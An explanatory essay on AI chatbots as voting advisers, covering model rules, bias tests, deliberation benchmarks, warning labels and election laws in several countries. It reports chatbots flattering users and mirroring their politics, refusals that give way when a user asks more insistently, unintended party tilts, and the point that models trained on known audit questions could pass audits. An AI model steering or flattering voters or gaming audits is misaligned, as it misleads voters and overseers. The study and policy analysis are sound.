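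Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, warn that people may misread both disagreement and agreement among advisers. Disagreement can look like failure even when the majority is very reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61 percent of cases. Agreement can be falsely reassuring, because advisers with the same blind spot will all make the same mistake.

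An attached user may never ask a second chatbot, which could be the main way attachment weakens competition. But companion app users who tried Study Bot warmed to it within weeks, so attachment may tie people to one company less firmly than it seems.

Users can also choose a chatbot that agrees with them. If conservatives mostly used one model and liberals another, the effects of the models' political leanings might roughly cancel out in a national election, which would make it hard for any single company to swing the result. But each side would hear fewer objections to its own views, and each company would have a loyal audience that trusted it. A company could still influence a primary, where most voters come from one side.

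Political parties would adapt as well. If a party gained an advantage because chatbots could read its website, its rivals could let chatbots read theirs. They would publish clearer positions and test what the main chatbots told voters about them. This would correct many accidental biases, though not one that a chatbot's owner had built in. It could also give chatbots a subtler kind of influence, because parties might write manifestos to suit the models, much as website owners write for search engines, and drop ideas that the models tended to summarize badly.

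Finally, some changes in votes would be improvements. In the German study, Gemini recommended the AfD to far more people than had voted for it, but the formula's matches account for about a third of that gap. That third could reflect voters whose views, at least on the study's three issues, fit the AfD better than the party they voted for. A net shift toward one party therefore doesn't prove that citizens have lost power. If thousands of people had been voting for the wrong party, accurate advice would move them in the same direction, and they would be better represented.

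### When all the conditions hold

The margin model multiplies its terms, so a large value for one can't make up for another close to zero. A lasting shift in power also requires someone to control the tilt and others to fail to correct it.

| Condition | How far it is met |
|---|---|
| Many voters ask a chatbot whom to choose | Partly. Millions of people use chatbots for political information, but requests for a choice seem much rarer. |
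| The advice changes their votes | Likely in unfamiliar races, and less so for well-known candidates. Nobody has measured it in a real election. |
| The advice leans the same way for most of them | Sometimes. Studies in several countries found that chatbots favored particular parties, but chatbots also tend to mirror their users. |
| The contest is close | True of some elections, and hard to know in advance. |
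| Someone can direct the tilt | Companies have the technical means, and so do governments that control them. The recommendation studies don't show that anyone has used them to win an election. |
| Others don't notice or can't correct it | Uncertain. Researchers found several tilts, but only with many test questions, and often couldn't explain them. |

A national race between two famous candidates meets few of these conditions apart from closeness. Most voters already have an opinion, and many outsiders are testing the chatbots. A primary for a minor office is much more vulnerable, because voters have little other information, a few hundred votes may decide it, and probably nobody is checking what chatbots say about the candidates. Any one of these offices carries little power, but a company whose model leaned the same way in thousands of such races could influence who becomes a judge, a school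 board member or a state legislator, and later who is in a position to run for higher office.

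## How models are trained to behave on civic topics

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot who she should vote for in a county judge race between two people she has never heard of. The chatbot could refuse, give her balanced information, ask what she cares about and match her to a candidate, or name one. The company that trains the model largely decides which response she gets, and it makes the same decision for millions of other users.

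### Four possible answers

A refusal protects the company from accusations of swaying the election and protects the voter from bad advice, but it leaves her to guess or skip the race. Refusals can also be uneven. In the Japanese election study, GPT-5 Mini declined more often for right-leaning profiles than for left-leaning ones.

Balanced information lets the voter weigh the candidates herself, but it takes more of her time, and the chatbot still chooses the facts. Equal treatment can even mislead her. If one candidate has been a judge for twenty years and a court has disciplined the other, two equally flattering paragraphs would hide the most useful thing she could learn.

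To match her with a candidate, the chatbot might ask whether she cares more about lighter sentences or faster trials, then explain which candidate is closer to her view. Voting advice applications do roughly the same thing. This approach respects her values, but it only works if the chatbot has the candidates' positions right, and she has to reveal her politics to a company. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who had Claude summarize the candidates, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was happy to upload a blank ballot but would never tell AI how he voted.

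When a model names a candidate immediately, it saves the user the most effort, and its answer may be better than a guess. But the model then supplies the values as well as the facts, and those values may be the same for everyone who asks.

Matching can easily turn into a recommendation. A chatbot that asks two questions and fills in the rest has weighted most of the issues itself. Showing the voter which of her answers decided the result would help, because she could then change one and see whether the match changed.

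### OpenAI's rules on political opinions

Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly, as Atkinson and Saproza note. Its current rules are in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI published the latest version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under this version the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side could just mean writing a speech for one party, so this doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT will endorse candidates.

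A rule's level of authority determines how firmly it binds the model. Nobody can override root rules. OpenAI's system instructions rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines are weakest, because the model can set them aside when the context suggests that the user would want it to. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025).

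In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the blogger Mowshowitz summarizes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, objectivity is a user-level rule, one step above a guideline. A user can turn it off, but only by asking. This matters for a chatbot that remembers its users. If objectivity were only a guideline, and someone who had complained about Republicans for months asked what a tax bill would do, the chatbot could give her the Democratic case because of her history. Under the user-level rule, it should give her a neutral account unless she asks for something else.

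The October 2026 version keeps this protection. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the model should not adopt a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers. But around the same time, the Princeton experiment with real accounts found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Developers can also turn off objectivity, so a companion app could give its character strong political opinions. They can't remove OpenAI's "red lines", which prohibit using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. A companion built to move lonely users toward a political party probably crosses these lines, while one that gives its opinion when asked probably doesn't. Many cases would fall between these two.

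### Autonomy without paternalism

Human agency is one of the five values in the new Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two ways to fail at this. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" may help a user do something they will regret, while one that privately decides what the user really wants replaces their judgment with its own.

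OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. If a voter wants to punish the mayor over potholes, for example, the model could mention that the challenger plans to cut the road budget. It should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. An agent that used such predictions to vote for its user without permission would seem to break this rule.

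Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice, and criticizes many of its new examples for having obvious answers. A model learns little about hard cases from such examples. One hard case is a user who has no firm views and wants a recommendation without a discussion.

### Rules on emotional reliance

OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who said it was meant to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Because the section is at root level, a companion app's developer can't override it. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

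OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. The company reported that an update to GPT-5 produced 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. These figures come from its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified the Model Spec's principles on how models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

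These rules could miss political deference. Someone with a job, a family and plenty of friends could ask ChatGPT about every race on the ballot and vote as it suggests without meeting the definition of emotional reliance. A rule about deference would have to cover what users do with the advice as well as how attached they are to the chatbot.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic trains Claude with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document addressed mainly to the model. Anthropic describes it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but acknowledges that training may not always make Claude follow it. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules.

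In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked directly, it can decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard seems right for someone who wants help with code, but it also permits a lot of political deference, because a busy voter might reflect carefully and still be glad to let Claude decide their vote for county judge.

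In 2024, Google had its Gemini app decline even basic questions about elections and refer people to Google Search. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of contentious issues. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7 percent to under 2 percent.

xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, these included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The same month, it added animated companions to the Grok app.

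### Testing for even-handedness

Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's goal as "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The company announced this goal during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that differ only in which political side they favor, such as a request for an essay arguing that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and a request for one arguing that the Republican approach is. Another model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued.

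Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic got broadly similar results with GPT-5 as the grader.

A separate score measured how often models acknowledged opposing arguments, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28 percent of cases. Two equally good one-sided essays can earn a high score for even-handedness, but a conservative who only asks for conservative essays will never see the opposing one. The test doesn't cover which party a model recommends. Versions of Gemini and Grok favored particular parties in the German and Japanese studies, although both companies' models had scored well on this test.

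OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, tests how models respond when the user's wording is slanted. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades each reply from 0 to 1 on faults such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying the user's emotional language, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models.

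*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defines "bias" and mainly tests for these behaviors. That is a fair criticism of the word "objective", but the behaviors are still worth measuring because an agreeable companion could harden a user's views by amplifying their anger.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies must be higher. Zu found that 3.9 percent of conversations in public collections were political. If the same share of ChatGPT replies is political, OpenAI's estimate implies that fewer than about one in 400 political replies showed signs of bias.

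### Comparing chatbots with human deliberation

Both companies grade what the model writes. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead measures how conversations with a model change people's opinions, and compares those changes with the ones that occur when citizens discuss the same questions with each other.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then retake the survey. People who disagree about whether support for nuclear power should rise may still agree that this is a legitimate way for opinions to change.

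The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals, and a control group discussed travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chatbot conversations with that in the original poll.

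Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations too. Chance alone would produce an association this strong in only about one or two of every hundred studies. The control group showed no clear association, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

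The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated DeepSeek-V3 highly and GPT-5 much lower on most measures. How much people like a chatbot may therefore be a poor indicator of how it influences them.

However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the original polls. Opinions became slightly more spread out, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but didn't test this.

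The benchmark is encouraging evidence about the direction of chatbots' influence, but it doesn't measure how they persuade people, so a model that moved people in the same direction with false claims would still do well. Half of the 12 topics were about chatbots themselves, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. They also warn against training models to match the results, since a chatbot might sometimes have good reason to move opinion the other way.

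None of the three tests gives the model a companion's personality or months of history with the user. A model could pass all of them and still influence a user who is attached to it in ways nobody has measured.

### When a refusal doesn't last

Claude first declined to recommend a candidate for mayor to Mia Taylor, then did so. ChatGPT similarly resisted naming the most libertarian candidate until Chris Johnson, a user in Georgia, told it to rely on voting records. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Atkinson and Saproza use the term "soft censorship" for training that discourages an answer without ruling it out.

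A chatbot may have good reason to change its answer. Johnson had given ChatGPT both a value and a kind of evidence to match. But it would be a failure if a user got a name just by repeating the same question more insistently. A chatbot that gives in to insistence offers little protection against steering, and its first refusal mainly stops people who don't know how to rephrase a question, who may well be the voters who most need help.

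Companies can't program a model's behavior line by line. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, explains that a model's behavior comes from deliberate design choices and from how those choices generalize, which isn't always as intended. For example, a model can learn to decline the exact question "Who should I vote for?" without learning when a recommendation is appropriate.

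### Neutral in whose eyes?

Even a model that follows its rules may seem biased to some users. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that an answer is neutral when the same percentage of people on each side agree that it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans approve of one answer about gun control, while 60 percent of each party approve of another. The second answer is more neutral by this definition, even though the first has higher average approval. If only 30 percent of each party approved of an answer, approval would also be equal, but the answer would be a worse choice.

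Stray rejects several alternatives. A model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to keep them from changing their minds. Requiring a model to tell the truth isn't enough either, because it could still deceive people by choosing which facts to present.

His definition leaves unclear what to do when one side's perspective depends on a false claim, and it is hard to apply in a country like Germany, which has many more than two sides. The definition also works only if both sides judge the same answer. Otherwise, a chatbot could win equal approval by giving liberals a liberal answer and conservatives a conservative one, since people tend to consider a chatbot unbiased when it agrees with them.

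### Training on approval

The human preferences that companies use in training can conflict with the rules. People tend to prefer political answers that match their own views, and Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback.

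Flattery is still a problem. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it also changed GPT-6 to use less flattering language for people using ChatGPT for free or on the cheap Go plan. It left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

Having a model enforce the written rules doesn't fully solve this problem. In one study, OpenAI had a model rank replies by how well they followed its Model Spec, and members of the public agreed with the rankings about 80 percent of the time. But the company acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Developers could instead ask users what they think of a reply weeks later, or after reading the other side's case. This would be slower and more expensive than collecting a thumbs-up.

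### Does refusing fail the voters who need help most?

The strongest objection to refusing is that it mainly hurts less-informed voters. Well-informed voters can read a party's manifesto or use a voting advice application, and many already do. In the German study, the least interested and least educated voters stood to gain most from Gemini's recommendations. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, told the New York Times that critics should consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching their options. A year earlier, he would have recommended an internet search instead, but he thinks AI tools are becoming more accurate.

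Defenders of refusal can reply that these voters are also the least likely to notice a mistake, such as Gemini's tilt toward the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza warn that, at worst, chatbots could nudge voters toward the "right" parties while appearing neutral. When a chatbot refuses to answer, people's mistakes at least remain independent of each other.

That is a good argument against naming a candidate without asking about the voter's values, but a weak one against helping. The chatbot could give an undecided German voter a link to the Wahl-O-Mat, which has a public method, and explain any of its questions the voter didn't understand. A county judge race may have no such tool and very little reliable information. The chatbot could still report what it found about each candidate, with links, and say when it has found too little to match the voter with anyone.

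## Laws, warnings and public alternatives

A company can change how its model answers political questions at any time. Researchers have tested a short warning to users as a protection that doesn't depend on the company, and governments have begun to write laws about chatbots.

### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change that opinion, and then gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.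 The control group read no warning.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or background checks for gun buyers, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle.

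The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent. The average reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, which is less than 48 percent of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The figures differ because the researchers calculated the percentage separately for each topic and gave more weight to the more precise results.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model had been instructed to argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.5. If this result holds up, a standard label could work even when nobody outside the company knows a model's hidden instructions.

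Orchinik and Rand found that the warning didn't detectably reduce trust in generative AI in general, but they didn't measure whether it made people distrust accurate information. It might also lead people to discount a balanced answer or a correct registration deadline, since the experiments tested only chatbots meant to persuade.

The researchers measured opinions right after one conversation, but people who see the same label every day may stop reading it. Recognizing a model's slant also didn't seem to protect people in Fisher and colleagues' small study. Nobody has tested a warning on people who are attached to a chatbot, and they might decide it applies only to other chatbots.

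### Companion laws leave politics out

Eight sets of rules come closest to covering political advice from an AI companion:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they cover advice on whom to vote for? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | No |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Only if it is manipulative or breaks political content rules |
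| Brazil's electoral resolution | In force since March 2026 | Yes, they ban it |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Only if it is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
| EU regulation on political advertising | In force since October 2025 | Mainly if a political actor is behind it |
| EU Digital Services Act, as applied to ChatGPT | OpenAI must comply by January 2027 | Indirectly, as a risk to assess |
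| US neutrality rules for federal purchases | Order signed in July 2025, contract guidance issued in December 2025 | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. Users who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't address political advice. A follow-up bill on companion chatbots went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' tracking page *SB 300* (2026).

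New York's law is similar. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and another section requires regular notices that the companion isn't human.

These notices probably do little to limit political influence. In experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, advice influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. Users who are attached to a companion also usually know that it is software. Orchinik and Rand gave people a more useful warning, that a model can be instructed to persuade them. Legislators could easily add a sentence like that to the existing notices.

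The laws may also miss the chatbots that most people use for company. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may still be unsure whether it includes general-purpose chatbots.

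A New York bill from January 2026, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), comes closer to regulating deference. It would cover nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. From 2027, companies could not let a chatbot present answers to minors as its personal opinions, claim to be an authority figure, flatter the user, or use personal information from more than 12 hours earlier. A chatbot that told a 17-year-old which party it preferred would seem to break the first rule, though the bill never mentions politics.

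Most of the people it aims to protect are too young to vote. But its restrictions would apply to every user until the company had checked their age, so an adult who refused the check would also get a chatbot without opinions or flattery.

### China's rules on emotional manipulation

China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), companies must not pander excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.

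The full text, translated into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also bars companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or control users psychologically. Companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needs a safety assessment.

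These rules address how attachment forms, which the American laws hardly do. A companion that used a person's loneliness to push a political view would probably break the ban on manipulation if it also harmed the person's legal rights or interests. But the same article prohibits content that conflicts with "core socialist values" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and training data must also conform to those values. A companion can therefore comply while giving millions of users the government's side of a political question. The fines in the measures are small, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), although other laws may allow larger ones.

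### Brazil bans the recommendation itself

Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritizing candidates or parties, even when a user asks (*Resolução nº 23.755*, 2026). Their systems also may not express electoral preferences or favor anyone indirectly. The ban applies to both companions and general assistants because it doesn't depend on how a chatbot is designed or marketed.

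Six months before the October election, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

*Boca de IA* (2026), a study by ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, tested seven chatbots with a dozen questions in March, before the ban, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to 78 percent. The whole increase came from Meta AI, which blocked election questions in March but ranked candidates in every relevant answer in May, after Meta switched it to a new model. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. ChatGPT's rise from 82 to 91 percent could be due to a single answer, since there were so few questions.

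ITS Rio also counted every kind of ranking, because no case law had settled what the ban covers. In one published answer, Claude said it couldn't recommend anyone, then described the candidates in the order of their poll results. A voter would probably not take that as advice, and a newspaper could print the same list.

The word "prioritize" causes a similar problem, because any list has to put some name first. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a survey of chatbot answers by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, shortly before the vote. The chatbots avoided recommending a candidate, but 98.7 percent of the answers that named both President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first. Caparroz notes that this isn't a sign of political preference, and a sitting president who leads many polls is an obvious person to start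 with. Chatbots could put the names in random order, as some places do on ballots.

The court also required companies to explain how they would comply. Eleven platforms filed plans, which included ways to avoid recommending how to vote (Mendes, *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check the plans because companies may keep parts confidential, as OpenAI (2026) did in its August filing. In September, prosecutors were investigating the platforms and asked the court about its meetings with AI companies (Jornal de Brasília, *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, 2026).

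The ban removes the most direct way for one model to move many votes in the same direction. But it applies equally to an unexplained endorsement and a careful match to a voter's stated priorities. It also doesn't stop a companion from changing someone's views on crime or taxes months before the campaign.

### Three European laws

The EU AI Act bans some manipulation. To prove a violation, a regulator must show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also show that people decided differently as a result, and that this caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

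Suppose a companion told a lonely user that it would be heartbroken if she voted for the Greens. That might count as a manipulative technique, but it would be hard to prove that it changed her vote, because her ballot is secret, or that it did significant harm, because one changed vote rarely does. The case would be stronger if the company had done this to a million users before a close election. A tilt that nobody intended, as Gemini's toward the AfD may have been, would almost certainly be legal under this rule.

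The EU's political advertising regulation requires labels that name the sponsor and explain any targeting. It also bans targeting that uses profiles built from sensitive data such as political opinions. If a party paid a companion app to mention its candidate, the app would have to disclose this. An ordinary answer that happens to favor a party isn't an advertisement. The regulation's definition of political advertising also includes messages that a company produces in-house and designs to influence a vote. This might cover a chatbot slanted by its owner, but regulators would need evidence that the slant was deliberate.

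The Digital Services Act may matter more, because it doesn't require proof that a particular answer did harm. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. It will also have to pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

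OpenAI should then look for risks such as a tilt toward one party, whether or not anyone intended it. How strictly the Commission will enforce the rules is unclear. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions to be settled only through supervision over the coming months. The strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains, so a small companion app would escape them even if its users were very attached to it.

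### Who decides what is neutral?

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy language models only if they are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Under guidance from December 2025, agencies must write these requirements into contracts.

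The order doesn't apply to a companion on someone's phone, but it could still affect one because companies often sell the same model to the government and the public. It also protects poorly against tilts like those in Germany and Japan, since it covers only judgments that developers build in on purpose.

A rule that requires neutrality gives power to whoever defines neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, which is one side's view in an American political dispute. Officials can also pressure companies without a neutrality law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. A company that fears losing contracts or facing an investigation may make its model more favorable to the government,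 and users would have no way to notice.

Free-speech law limits some of these measures in the United States. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. A law that told chatbots what to say about candidates would face a similar challenge. So would a ban like Brazil's, because it forbids an answer that a citizen has asked for. However, courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was.

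Even narrow laws meet opposition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that in December 2025 the federal government ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds.

Rules on disclosure and testing are easier to defend than rules on content. If a company has to publish how often its model recommends each party, voters can judge the numbers themselves, and no official has to decide which answers are right. A government can still use such rules to pressure companies if it writes the test questions or chooses who grades the answers.

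### Audits that resemble real use

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared several chatbots with two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. De León, Votta and colleagues report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 percent. The Christian Democrats and several other parties hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched their positions perfectly. The centrist party D66, which also rarely appeared, went on to win the most votes.

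The authority warned voters that chatbots could steer them toward parties that don't share their views. The warning may help voters who hear it, but it doesn't require companies to change anything. Data protection law could give the authority a stronger basis for action. In the EU, political opinions are sensitive data, which companies can generally store and use only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. Privacy regulators, as well as electoral ones, therefore have reason to oversee a companion that remembers which politicians its user admires.

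Rules for chatbots need regular testing. Nascimento (2026) argues in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil has a ban but no public tests of whether chatbots obey it. Badouard reports that regulators in France and the rest of Europe are recruiting data specialists to develop new ways of auditing chatbots as the French presidential election of April 2027 approaches.

Most audits so far would miss the effects of a long relationship. ITS Rio opened new accounts and started a new chat for every question so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers. This makes chatbots easier to compare, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT would tell someone who has confided in it for a year. The Princeton team's browser extension is a better model because it sent questions through volunteers' own accounts. Auditors could also easily test what happens when a user repeats a question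 more insistently or asks about minor local races.

Auditors should also keep some questions secret, because companies that know every question in advance can train a model to pass the audit without changing how it answers ordinary users. Several independent auditors would be better than one, especially if the government appoints the first.

### Letting a public tool do the matching

Public voting advice applications can help voters decide without asking a language model to choose for them. Simon thinks that companies shouldn't give personalized voting advice unless it is accurate, consistent and transparent, and that chatbots should otherwise send people to official election sites or trusted voting tools. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines for large platforms similarly recommend that AI systems direct users to authoritative sources.

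A link is easy to require and doesn't restrict what else a chatbot may say. It could be especially useful to a user who is attached to the chatbot and might not otherwise look for a second opinion. But the user has to follow the link, and these applications have mostly failed to attract the people who know least about politics.

The chatbot could instead run the questionnaire within the conversation. It would ask each question, explain unfamiliar terms, send the answers to the public formula and show the result. The voter would get the convenience of a chatbot, and anyone could still check the arithmetic. Parties could also challenge the tool, as the small party Volt did in 2019, when it took Germany's Wahl-O-Mat to court for letting voters compare only eight parties at a time. The court ordered the tool offline, and it returned within days, after the two sides settled.

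Errors could still enter before the formula calculates a match. Suppose a voter says that rents are far too high but that she doesn't want tower blocks on her street. The questionnaire asks whether the government should make it easier to build homes, and the chatbot has to record "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". It could also influence her by how it explains the question. To reduce both problems, it should show her the original wording and let her confirm every answer before the match is calculated. Researchers could test whether the chatbot changes people's answers by having them fill in the questionnaire twice, once alone and once with the chatbot.

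Brazil's resolution might prohibit this arrangement, because a voting advice application ranks parties and the ban applies even when the user asks for a ranking. An exception for tools with a published formula would allow it.

A government that controlled the official tool could also steer voters through the requirement. The law could let chatbots choose among several tools, as long as each has a published method, includes every party on the ballot and is independent of the government.

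The largest gap is in local elections. A national tool for a dozen parties is manageable, but the United States has thousands of small races. Some states, including California and Washington, already publish official guides with candidate statements. If election offices collected short answers from every local candidate and published them in a form that software can read, chatbots would at least have the right names and the candidates' own words.
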